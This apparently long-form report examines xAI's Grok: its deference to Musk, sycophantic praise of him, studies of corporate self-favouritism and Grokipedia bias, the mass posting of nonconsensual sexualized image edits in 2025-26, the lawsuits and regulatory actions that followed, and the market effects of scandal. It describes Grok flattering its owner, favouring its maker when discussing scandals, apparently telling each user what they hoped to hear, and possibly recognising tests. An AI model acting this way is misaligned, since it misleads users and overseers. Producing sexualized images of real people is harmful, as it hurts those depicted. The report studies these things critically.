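xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". If a user asked about such preferences, Grok was to give its own reasoned view. In a comment in the prompt, a developer wrote that adopting Musk's public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was on the way, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The comment suggests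 that xAI saw the prompt line as a temporary fix.

The explanation is believable, and it makes the problem harder to fix. Engineers can delete an instruction to consult Musk, but here the model had inferred from true and widely known facts about itself that its owner's opinion was relevant.

### Praise for Musk, and replies against him

In November 2025, @grok began ranking Musk above almost anyone at almost anything. It called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ, according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. It also said he would make a better communist than Stalin. Many of the replies soon disappeared from X, according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James*.

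Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things about me". Some users were certainly trying to bait Grok, for example by asking who would be best at drinking urine. But Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that many of the questions were straightforward and that Musk didn't explain what was adversarial about them. The Verge also asked the private Grok chatbot to compare Musk with James, and it answered that James had "a significantly better physique". That was only one question, but it suggests that the cause was how xAI had set up the public bot.

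The published prompt didn't show what that was. xAI had updated it three days before The Verge's report, and it still included an instruction not to rely on beliefs that Musk or xAI had stated. That instruction doesn't forbid flattery, since a model can avoid borrowing Musk's opinions and still rate him too highly.

Grok has also continued to contradict Musk. It did so in June 2025 in a reply about right-wing violence, a subject he cared about enough to demand a change. Hvylya's *Musk Tried to Build an Anti-Woke AI* summarizes an argument by a writer named Williams that Grok's answers still agree with fact-checkers despite attempts to shift them. Williams attributes this to the incentives for building a language model, which are "radically different" from those for posting on social media, where Musk can please a partisan audience with falsehoods.

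An exchange in November 2026 shows how hard such replies can be to interpret. Musk responded to a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade and asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true. Grok called them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked Grok to confirm that Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes" and listed posts in which the account's owner had welcomed being called a Nazi and praised Hitler's views. It added that Musk had replied to and reposted the account several times before. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) treats the second reply as Grok turning on its owner.

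Grok may equally have given each person roughly the answer they hoped for. It supported Musk's meme and his critic's accusation. Its answer to the critic cited specific posts that other people could look up, so it was more than flattery. To separate honesty from agreeableness, someone would have to ask both questions from several accounts, including Musk's, and compare the answers.

### Measuring loyalty

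Promptfoo's scores don't support its claim that Grok 4 was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tested. Grok's average fell from 0.655 to 0.514 on topics related to Musk, and Promptfoo interpreted the drop as criticism. But a lower score on its scale means a more right-wing answer. A reply defending Tesla against regulators would probably lower the average, and one defending Musk might too.

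Grokipedia allows a better test of favouritism. xAI launched this online encyclopedia in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, and xAI's language model writes the articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians. It uses a text classifier to estimate how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives or liberals.

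In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies were further to the right than Wikipedia's for 89% of the 572 Republicans, while the average for the 590 Democrats hardly differed. Sorting politicians by voting record makes this look less like bias towards one party. In November, among 1,022 current and former members of Congress, the text's apparent lean to the right increased with a politician's conservatism about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and the most liberal politicians' biographies were further to the left on Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which resembles the way @grok picks up the tone of a thread.

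The researchers then checked whether Grok favoured Musk's allies. America PAC, his political fundraising group, had spent at least $100,000 in races involving 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies had moved to the right by 0.172 on average, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, though the groups are too small to rule out modest favouritism. The classifier also can't always distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them in more detail.

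Grok does treat Musk's company favourably. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Other models scored how favourable each reply was. The researchers then estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed their own maker than expected from how they treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. This comparison accounts for the possibility that xAI's scandals were worse than other companies'.

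xAI's models scored highest of the seven developers' models for favouring their own maker, at 0.148 on a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism). DeepSeek's scored 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036, so xAI's score was about three times Anthropic's and four times OpenAI's. The models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism.

At all four companies with a measurable bias, each company's newest model was its least biased. The newer models may really have improved, or they may be better at recognizing a test. The experiment also doesn't show whether xAI intended the bias. Finke and Casper consider that a company might train a model to be biased on purpose, that the bias might be a side effect of other training, or that a model might develop it unprompted. The third possibility would fit xAI's account of the July 2025 searches, in which Grok reasoned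 on its own that it should agree with the company.

One of the 206 stories was about those searches. The researchers asked Grok 4.3 how a user should change their dealings with xAI after reading the story. Grok answered, "No changes needed," and described the behaviour as "a transient reasoning quirk". This was the most favourable reply about xAI that they recorded from the model.

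## The sexualized images of 2025–26 and the legal response

Grok's most harmful scandal involved pictures and had almost nothing to do with its politics. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking @grok to alter them, with requests such as "put her in a bikini". The account posted the altered picture in the same thread, where every reader could see it, often including the woman. Users did the same with photographs of children. Within two weeks @grok had posted more than four million images, and by the two main estimates between 41% and 65% of them were sexualized.

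People had been using @grok to put women in bikinis or lingerie since at least May 2025, so xAI had months of notice. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state of Virginia says xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December.

### Making and publishing in one step

Nonconsensual intimate imagery means sexual or undressed pictures of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. AI versions existed before Grok. In December 2017, Reddit users were already making fake nudes of celebrities with a face-swapping model. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the trade that developed afterwards. Specialized apps make the pictures, forums and social networks spread them, advertisements and search engines bring in customers, cloud companies host the software,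 and card companies process the payments.

Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with a sexualized image has to find an app, pay for it, save the picture and post it somewhere. Separate businesses usually handle these steps, and any of them can refuse to take part. Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known forum for such images, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it.

On X, a user could have Grok sexualize a woman's photograph with a single reply to her post. @grok published the altered image beneath the post, where her friends and colleagues were likely to see it. Because xAI owned both the model and the network, no other company was in a position to block the image before it was published.

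Rival chatbots could make similar pictures. Ding and colleagues cite a Wired report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. But those chatbots gave the picture only to the person who asked for it, who had to post it elsewhere for others to see it.

### How many images there were

Three groups estimated how much of @grok's output was sexual. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, analysed 20,000 of its images for AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted the account's image posts with data from an analytics company. They used one AI model to find images of women in a set of 525,000 and another to judge which were sexual, and they checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against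 online abuse, sorted a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI and extrapolated the result to all 4.6 million that Grok made in the period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's counts.

| Estimate | Period covered | Images examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
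| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualized, including about 23,000 of children |

The Center's figure for children comes from only 101 images in its sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Chance would move the figure of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. That figure depends far more on the definition of "sexualized", which included anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center also did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edit. The total therefore includes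 people who altered pictures of themselves and probably some people who don't exist. One woman could also appear in it many times, so it isn't a count of victims.

Some writers have overstated how precise or severe the estimates are. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* calls the 3 million images "explicit", though many showed swimwear. Vergnolle's (2026) *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, a legal category that might not cover every picture that met the Center's definition.

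The scale is not in serious doubt, however. Ding and colleagues cite a separate measurement of more than 6,700 images an hour. The Times estimate averages about 8,300 an hour over its period and the Center's about 11,400 over its own, which is reasonable agreement for teams that used different definitions. The Center had reason to dislike Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech in a case that a court dismissed, but the Times reporters reached a similar conclusion from their own data. The forum Mr. Deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. @grok posted more sexualized images than that every day, though most were far milder than the forum's videos.

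All three estimates cover only what @grok posted in public. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that material from the private app and website was far more explicit. Working with Wired, the group examined about 800 pieces of content recovered from these private sources and judged that nearly a tenth showed very young-looking people in sexual activity. The sample was not random, so the proportion cannot be generalized to the app as a whole.

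### From Musk's bikini to the January restrictions

On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that he also reposted one of Bill Gates in a bikini. Over the next nine days @grok posted about fourteen times as many images as in the nine days before, when it had posted 311,762. Musk's posts probably contributed, since he has a very large following. But the editing feature was also new, and Bouchaud's sample, which starts on Christmas Day, suggests that the trend for bikini images had already begun. On 2 January, as complaints mounted, Musk wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at an image of a toaster in a bikini.

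Musk then warned users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and X repeated the warning. This put the responsibility on the person typing the request and covered only illegal pictures. A statement from X's safety team concentrated on images of children, but Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* points out that many countries also forbid sexual fakes of adults. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the network's engagement was the highest in its history, without mentioning the images. Over the next two days, Musk published or reshared at least thirty posts celebrating Grok's features and growth.

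X first restricted @grok's image replies on 8 January, or 9 January in some accounts, by limiting them to paying users. In July 2025, xAI had turned off Grok's text replies on the same day that the antisemitic posts caused an outcry. This time it left image replies on for more than a week after requests surged, and then kept them on for subscribers. According to Ding and colleagues, the limit was less effective than it seemed because several products use the same image model, and people who did not pay could still reach it through the Grok app, the Grok website and another editing tool on X.

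On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" nude pictures of minors made with Grok. Even if true, this didn't answer the complaint, because most of the reported images of children showed them in scanty clothing. Later that day X said @grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers. The company also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal.

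AI Forensics found that the share of @grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Those dates are before or on the day of the announcement, so either xAI must already have been tightening its safeguards or the remaining paying users were asking for different things. Either way, the company could greatly reduce the problem within days once it acted.

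### What reporters could still do

Conger and colleagues found that after the change @grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new rule didn't apply to the private app or website. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after the curbs, and it still produced sexualized images of people, even when told that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. The usual excuse, that a model has no way to detect whether somebody has consented, doesn't apply when the user has given such a warning. xAI replied to the reporters' questions with a stock message, "Legacy Media Lies."

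On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. In March xAI limited image generation on the app and website to subscribers too. In June, IBTimes UK reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized fakes of famous women. In the same report, Google's Gemini refused one request but produced an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand, so Grok wasn't the only product with weak safeguards.

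### Why consent matters and offence doesn't

The antisemitic posts of July 2025 appalled many people, but most hateful speech is legal in the United States, and a company can look for customers who don't mind it. A sexualized picture of a real woman, however, has an identifiable victim. Conger and colleagues quote one woman's post on X about a picture of her: "I didn't give you my permission." Her complaint stands whether other users are horrified or amused, because they can't consent for her. No one can legally consent to sexual images of children.

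The usual anti-"woke" defence is much weaker for these images. xAI can argue that a crude joke about a politician is candid, or that people who dislike it are too sensitive. But a fake photograph of a private person undressed is not an opinion, and it can't be a suppressed truth because what it shows never happened.

Many statutes still cover only nudity or sexual acts, so a bikini edit may be legal even if it humiliates the person. In spring 2026, Canadian MPs amended a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images but voted down a proposal to cover other sexualized or humiliating edits, such as pictures of people covered in blood or bruises.

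Most American laws on intimate deepfakes also target people other than the toolmaker. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found that only five explicitly mention technology companies. The rest punish the individuals who make, request or share the pictures. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, does require platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours. But that duty took effect only in May 2026, four months after the flood of sexualized images, and it applies only after an image is published, so the victim's followers may be able to see it for two days before it is removed.

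The few laws aimed at toolmakers differ in ways that matter for Grok. Tennessee's covers tools "designed for the purpose" of making such material, and xAI can argue that Grok is a general assistant. Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue the developer of any image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make such material. In May 2026 Minnesota went further and barred app and website owners from letting users "nudify" pictures at all.

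### Blocks and investigations abroad

Governments outside the United States moved first, and the fastest of them simply cut off access.

| Place | First steps | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January |
| European Union | Opened a formal investigation in January | Investigation unresolved on 3 December |
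| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January | The data protection regulator opened a second on 3 February |
| Ireland | Police were investigating 200 reports by 14 January | The data protection regulator opened an investigation in February; police had 244 cases by 3 March |
| France | Ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January; police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | Musk missed a hearing on 20 April; prosecutors said the investigation would continue |
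| Canada | The privacy commissioner investigated | Found on 11 June that Grok had violated privacy law |

The blocks produced results within days. Malaysia restored access after X added safety measures. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, when xAI agreed to remove certain tools. With a block, the company loses users immediately and nobody has to prove a case, but people who were using the chatbot for homework lose access too. After lifting a block, the government has to detect any lapse in the safeguards itself.

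Investigations are slower and can lead to lasting penalties. The European Commission's inquiry falls under the Digital Services Act, which Poland had invoked over the July 2025 posts and which allows the Commission to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Vergnolle, who has studied how the act should have prevented the scandal, calls the case a critical test and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. Europe has meanwhile added a ban on nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, while the investigation under the older law was still unfinished.

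Enforcing the act against X may also bring the Commission into conflict with the American government. In late 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros in a case unrelated to Grok's images, partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users. X challenged the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

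The French investigation began with allegations about X's algorithms and data, and later expanded to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, and said that the absence of anyone they had summoned would not stop the investigation. Ireland's police cases differ in that many may end with charges against users. About half of the 244 cases involved suspected child sexual abuse material.

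### Apple's threat

Apple could also have cut off many of Grok's users without going to court. In January 2026, campaigners and three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. According to Ding and colleagues, NBC News reported on 14 April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes.

An app removed from Apple's store can't easily reach new iPhone customers, and xAI can't win Apple over with provocation. But Apple has not policed apps that make sexualized images consistently. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress women in photographs. Apple and Google take a share of such apps' revenue. Both removed dozens after press coverage, which suggests that embarrassment still influences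 the companies that distribute Grok, even if it has little effect on xAI.

### American officials and private plaintiffs

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and soon ordered xAI to stop. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* accuses the company of creating sexualized images or "aiding and abetting" others in creating them. Under this theory, xAI is responsible even if the user had the idea.

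Thirty-five attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter on 23 January, asking how it would make Grok incapable of producing these images, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok may edit their content. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists the signatories, who included Republicans from Utah, Idaho and Kansas. The signatories would probably have disagreed with one another about Grok's views on gender or immigration.

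Private plaintiffs had already begun to sue. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a case in New York on 15 January. She said people had used Grok to make sexualized fakes of her, including one from a photograph of her as a child. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over images that a Grok user had allegedly made from pictures of them. The law firm Lieff Cabraser represents minors in a class action, and its page *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) summarizes the claim that xAI knowingly designed the image generator and profited from the abuse. Jess Asato, a British MP, sued in June for misuse of private information. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, alleges that Grok posted sexualized pictures of her, some with her hijab removed. Most nudity laws would not apply to a picture of a woman's hair, even though she had chosen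 to cover hers and Grok's users had not asked her permission.

Baltimore sued xAI on 24 March under the city's consumer protection law (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*). The city's lawyers described it as the largest city to sue xAI over such images. States sued in the autumn under the same kind of law. The plaintiffs in all of these suits still have to prove their allegations.

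### "Not a failure but a feature"

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, Jay Jones and Dan Rayfield, both Democrats, filed separate but similar lawsuits against SpaceX, X, xAI and related companies. Jones alleges that the defendants' safeguards were deliberately weak and that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users.

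According to Rankin, some of the evidence Jones cites comes from xAI's marketing. The complaint quotes the 2023 promise to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and cites the Spicy mode that xAI later sold for producing nudity. The 2023 slogan is weak evidence, since Grok couldn't make images then. Spicy mode is stronger evidence, because it shows that xAI wanted customers who were looking for sexual images. But selling nudity is different from selling pictures of real people who haven't consented, and a safeguard would have to distinguish between the two.

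Jones also alleges that most major developers designed their products to prevent sexualized images, and that xAI "declined to implement these safeguards". The published system prompt partly supports him. It told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Giving users the benefit of the doubt is reckless in a tool that edits photographs of strangers, because a mistake harms a child. The wording can still be read innocently, since nineteen-year-olds are teenagers, many adults call themselves girls, and a model that refused every request containing either word would be tiresome. The prompt also doesn't show how much it influenced the pictures, since image tools usually have their own filters.

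Virginia also alleges that after X limited image replies to subscribers in January, users kept making nonconsensual images and the change "simply made that generation profitable". Later that month, X announced that it had stopped edits of real people in revealing clothes. The complaint calls that announcement false, deceptive or misleading because the app and website could still make such edits. Jones also alleges that users openly shared ways around Grok's remaining limits and that the companies were slow to respond.

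The claim about a "feature" could mean that xAI wanted people to make these images, or that it wanted a permissive product and accepted that some people would make them. The evidence supports the second reading much better. Virginia doesn't have to prove the first, because it sued under its Consumer Protection Act and mainly accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Office of the Attorney General of Virginia, presents the case as one for the "millions of Virginians" with X accounts who trusted those assurances. The company's attitude to provocation hardly matters if the state can show that X said it had stopped something when it knew it hadn't.

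That choice of law makes sense because few statutes mention toolmakers, but it makes the case less about the women in the pictures. It also makes the possible penalty hard to predict. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and will have to prove the number at trial. The total would be trivial for SpaceX if a court counted a handful of misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million account holders. Virginia has also asked the court to bar further violations and make the companies give up any money they made from past ones. Oregon has made similar requests.

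Both complaints rely heavily on published journalism. That is a weakness for now, because the reporting shows more about what Grok produced than about what xAI's managers intended. But a lawsuit that goes ahead can force a company to hand over internal messages. A judge in Richmond would therefore not have to rely on xAI's own account of who changed what, as outsiders did after the "white genocide" replies and the antisemitic posts.

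### xAI's reply and its suits against users

xAI answered that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without their consent have a place on X or in Grok. It said that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, that it tests and adjusts them as abusers change tactics, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. People who try to make such material, it added, should face prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law".

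xAI has taken some of them to court itself. Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reports a case it filed on 14 July 2026 against a man it accuses of using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images, in breach of its terms of service. It was among the first cases of its kind by a technology company. By November xAI had brought at least three in federal court, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

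Part of this defence is sound. People did ask for the pictures, some of them committed crimes, and suing them may deter others. Every image service also has users who look for gaps in its rules. But "bad actors" is a poor description of what happened in January. Hundreds of thousands of requests a day, many of them a few words long and posted in public, don't look like a few people outwitting a safeguard. Users' guilt also doesn't absolve the company, which made and published the pictures.

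The claim to have acted promptly is stronger for @grok than for the private chatbot. @grok's output had largely changed two weeks after the surge began, but the chatbot was still producing sexualized images when Reuters tested it after the curbs. Fakes of famous women were still on Grok's service in June.

### New Mexico's suit against Musk

On 1 December 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed an 83-page complaint in Santa Fe against xAI and Musk personally. The defendants also include SpaceX, according to Willis's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (2026), and X, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). Torrez alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexican adults and children without their knowledge, and that the defendants released the chatbot without adequate safeguards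 despite repeated warnings, some from their own staff.

Virginia's case centres on customers whom X allegedly misled. New Mexico's case covers them too, but also alleges harm to particular residents and treats the images as a public nuisance, a legal term for something that damages a whole community. Torrez also claims that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X "without notice or consent". He is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation of the state's Unfair Practices Act, the defendants' profits, and orders to end the deceptive practices and the nuisance, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026).

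If the court counted only dozens of images, the fines would come to a few hundred thousand dollars. An order on how Grok must handle photographs of real people would hurt xAI more than those fines, and so might testimony from Musk about what he knew while he was sharing bikini pictures. As of 3 December, Bot Mutiny had found no answer from the defendants and no hearing date.

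## Who punishes and who rewards a provocative AI brand

A court can fine xAI whatever its customers think of the complaint, but most other penalties for a scandal depend on how people react. A company that sells to nearly everyone usually loses users and business after a scandal, while a small company that advertises its lack of caution may gain them.

### When a scandal attracts more users than it drives away

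Suppose a company has a share s of all chatbot users. An incident drives away a fraction l of them and attracts a fraction g of everyone else. The company loses ls and gains g(1 − s), so its share changes by:

g(1 − s) − ls

The brand gains users when s, its share of potential users, is below g/(g + l), where l is the fraction of existing users who leave and g is the fraction of outsiders who join. With invented values of 10% for l and 1% for g, each existing user is ten times as likely to leave as each outsider is to join.

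| Share before the incident | Points lost | Points gained | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.4 | −5.6 |
| About 9% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.98 | +0.78 |

The company with 60% of users could offend many of them and has few other people left to attract. Nearly everyone is a potential new user for the company with 2%, so it gains more users than it loses even if provocation strongly repels its existing users and only slightly attracts everyone else. A scandal may also make people aware of an obscure chatbot, whereas almost everyone already knows about ChatGPT.

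A reputation for provocation changes both l and g. The company has fewer easily offended users to lose because such people tend not to sign up, and those who chose a chatbot because it swears are less likely to leave when it swears at someone. If only 2% of users leave and g stays at 1%, the break-even share rises from about 9% to 33%.

The same arithmetic limits how much share the strategy can win. If similar incidents keep happening, the company's share moves towards the break-even point and stays there. With the first set of numbers, a company that relied on scandal alone would never exceed about 9%.

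Legal costs lower the result further, and popularity doesn't reduce them as it can reduce l. Let c be the cost of fines, settlements and lawyers, measured in the points of market share the same money could have bought. The result is now g(1 − s) − ls − c, and the break-even share falls to (g − c)/(g + l). If c is half a point, that is about 4.5%. If c is a full point, no company comes out ahead, because even one with no users to lose can't gain more than g.

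### Brands that took sides

The marketing paper *Should Your Brand Pick a Side?* (Hydock, Paharia and Blair, 2021) presents a similar calculation for companies that take political positions. It assumes that half the public supports a company's stance and half opposes it, that half of the customers who disagree leave, and that a quarter of the non-customers who agree join. In the terms used above, l is 25% and g is 12.5%, so the break-even share is a third. A brand with 90% of the market would fall to about 69%, while one with 10% would rise to about 19%.

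Their experiments supported the pattern. Customers who disagreed with a brand's stance were about twice as likely to leave as non-customers who agreed were to join, but brands with small market shares still gained customers overall. In one experiment, a small brand gained customers by taking a stance that 72% of participants opposed. Good quality didn't protect the large brands, because people were willing to accept somewhat lower quality or pay more to buy from a company that shared their politics.

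Perceived sincerity mattered too. In an artificial market for sneakers, the researchers told some participants that a brand had taken a position on gun control that insiders considered genuine, and told others that insiders considered it a marketing ploy. The small brand's share of choices rose from 26% to 38% when the stance seemed genuine and fell to 18% when it seemed fake. The large brand's share fell from 61% to 47% at best.

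xAI would seem to do well on this measure. Few people doubt that Musk means what he says about "woke" AI, and a rival that copied him would look like an imitator. But gun control is a dispute on which millions of people take each side, and a company chooses when to comment on it. xAI did not choose to praise Hitler in July 2025, and it apologized afterwards. The experiments therefore fit Musk's slogans better than they fit Grok's scandals, which probably attract fewer outsiders than a slogan does and repel more users.

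*Corporate Political Positioning and Sales* (2023) notes that hardly any research directly links a company's politics to what people buy, and that Hydock and colleagues relied on laboratory experiments. Investors' reactions also vary. In *The price of taking a stance*, Ober (2020) reports research co-written by Nooshin Warren, a marketing professor at the University of Arizona, which found that the effect on a company's finances depends on how well its position fits its stakeholders' views.

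### The case of Tesla

Tesla, Musk's car company, provides much better sales data. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, used monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid vehicles in every US county. Tesla's sales had stalled for several possible reasons, including a lack of new models and stronger competition. To isolate Musk's effect, the researchers compared how sales changed in Democratic and Republican counties after October 2022, when he bought Twitter.

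Before that month, Democratic counties had been moving towards Tesla faster than Republican ones, but afterwards the trend reversed. For a hypothetical all-Democratic county compared with an all-Republican one, the two trends differed by about 0.2 Teslas a month for every 10,000 registered vehicles. Sales of other electric and hybrid vehicles shifted by almost exactly the same amount in the opposite direction, so the buyers seem to have gone to competitors.

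If the old trend had continued, Tesla would have sold about 1.02 million more vehicles by April 2025. A second method, which compared Tesla with other electric and hybrid vehicles in the same counties, gave 1.26 million. These losses equal 67% to 83% of Tesla's sales in the period. By the first quarter of 2025, monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without Musk's politics.

The gain among Republicans was close to zero. In NBC polls, the share of Republicans with a positive view of Musk rose from 30% in 2021 to 75% in 2025, but Tesla sales in the most Republican counties only continued their earlier slow rise. Gillingham and colleagues assume no Republican gain in their main estimates, based on this pattern and several surveys. If Musk won over some Republican buyers, Tesla lost fewer sales than they estimate. The estimate would also be too high if something else discouraged Democrats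 in particular from buying Teslas after October 2022. Still, the two methods rest on different assumptions and roughly agree, and the estimate of a million lost sales would have to be very wrong for Tesla to have gained sales overall.

Tesla's experience shows two problems with the simple formula. First, it treats all users as equally likely to leave, but Musk offended Democrats, who had been far more likely than Republicans to buy a Tesla. Second, approval helps a company only if people act on it. If nobody does, g is zero, and a company of any size loses users in a scandal.

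People who approve of Musk can act on it much more easily with Grok than with Tesla. A Republican who admires him may have no use for an electric car, but can download a free app in a minute. But users can leave Grok just as easily, and the many people who use several chatbots can drop it without replacing it.

### App users after July 2025 and January 2026

Grok's market share is small enough for a scandal to help it. In early 2026, Google's Gemini had more than 750 million monthly users and ChatGPT had an estimated 810 million, according to Fortune (2026). AIgazine (2026), citing the traffic-measurement company Similarweb, put Grok at just over 60 million in January. Grok's share of the three services' combined users would then be less than 4%, or about 7% using SpaceX's broader count of 117 million. These percentages are rough because the combined totals count many people more than once.

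Grok's revenue rose after its antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025, but the scandal may not have been the cause. The iPhone app took in $99,000 that day and $419,000 three days later, while daily downloads rose from 52,000 to 197,000, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike with “Waifu” Companion* (2025). xAI had launched Grok 4 on 9 July, together with a subscription costing $300 a month. People who paid that much were probably responding to the new model rather than to the posts.

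MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* concludes that the posts did not hurt this growth. The figures can't establish that, because they don't show how much revenue would have grown if xAI had launched Grok 4 without a Nazi scandal the day before. They do rule out a customer revolt large enough to cancel the effect of a new model.

Grok's companions give a rough idea of how much provocation sells by itself. xAI released them on 14 July, including the sexualized character Ani, for subscribers paying $30 a month. By the next day downloads had risen 40%, to 171,000, but revenue had risen only 9%. Grok 4 had quadrupled daily revenue within three days, so on this evidence a better model raised revenue far more than the companions did.

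The companions may have been worth more over a longer period. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) reports that the app earned $2.6 million after store fees in June and $6.8 million in August. Appfigures, which estimates app sales, credits the new model, the companions, video generation and Musk's promotion for the growth. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in xAI, found that mobile use rose almost 40% in July and also points to Grok 4 and the companions.

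In January 2026, at the height of the scandal over sexualized images, Grok's monthly users rose from about 47 million to 60 million and its monthly downloads from about 11 million to 16 million, according to Similarweb. Grok had already grown for three months in a row, so some of this would probably have happened anyway. But growth also accelerated, with Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) finding that worldwide daily use rose 56% in the first quarter, up from 29% the quarter before.

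Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* puts the January peak higher, at more than 20 million downloads, and links much of the growth to the feature that let people undress others in pictures. If that is right, these users came for the feature, not because they had read that it outraged people. The formula counts them in g along with the people attracted by the outrage. But people who like a company for offending its critics may stay after it fixes the fault, while those who wanted the pictures have no reason to.

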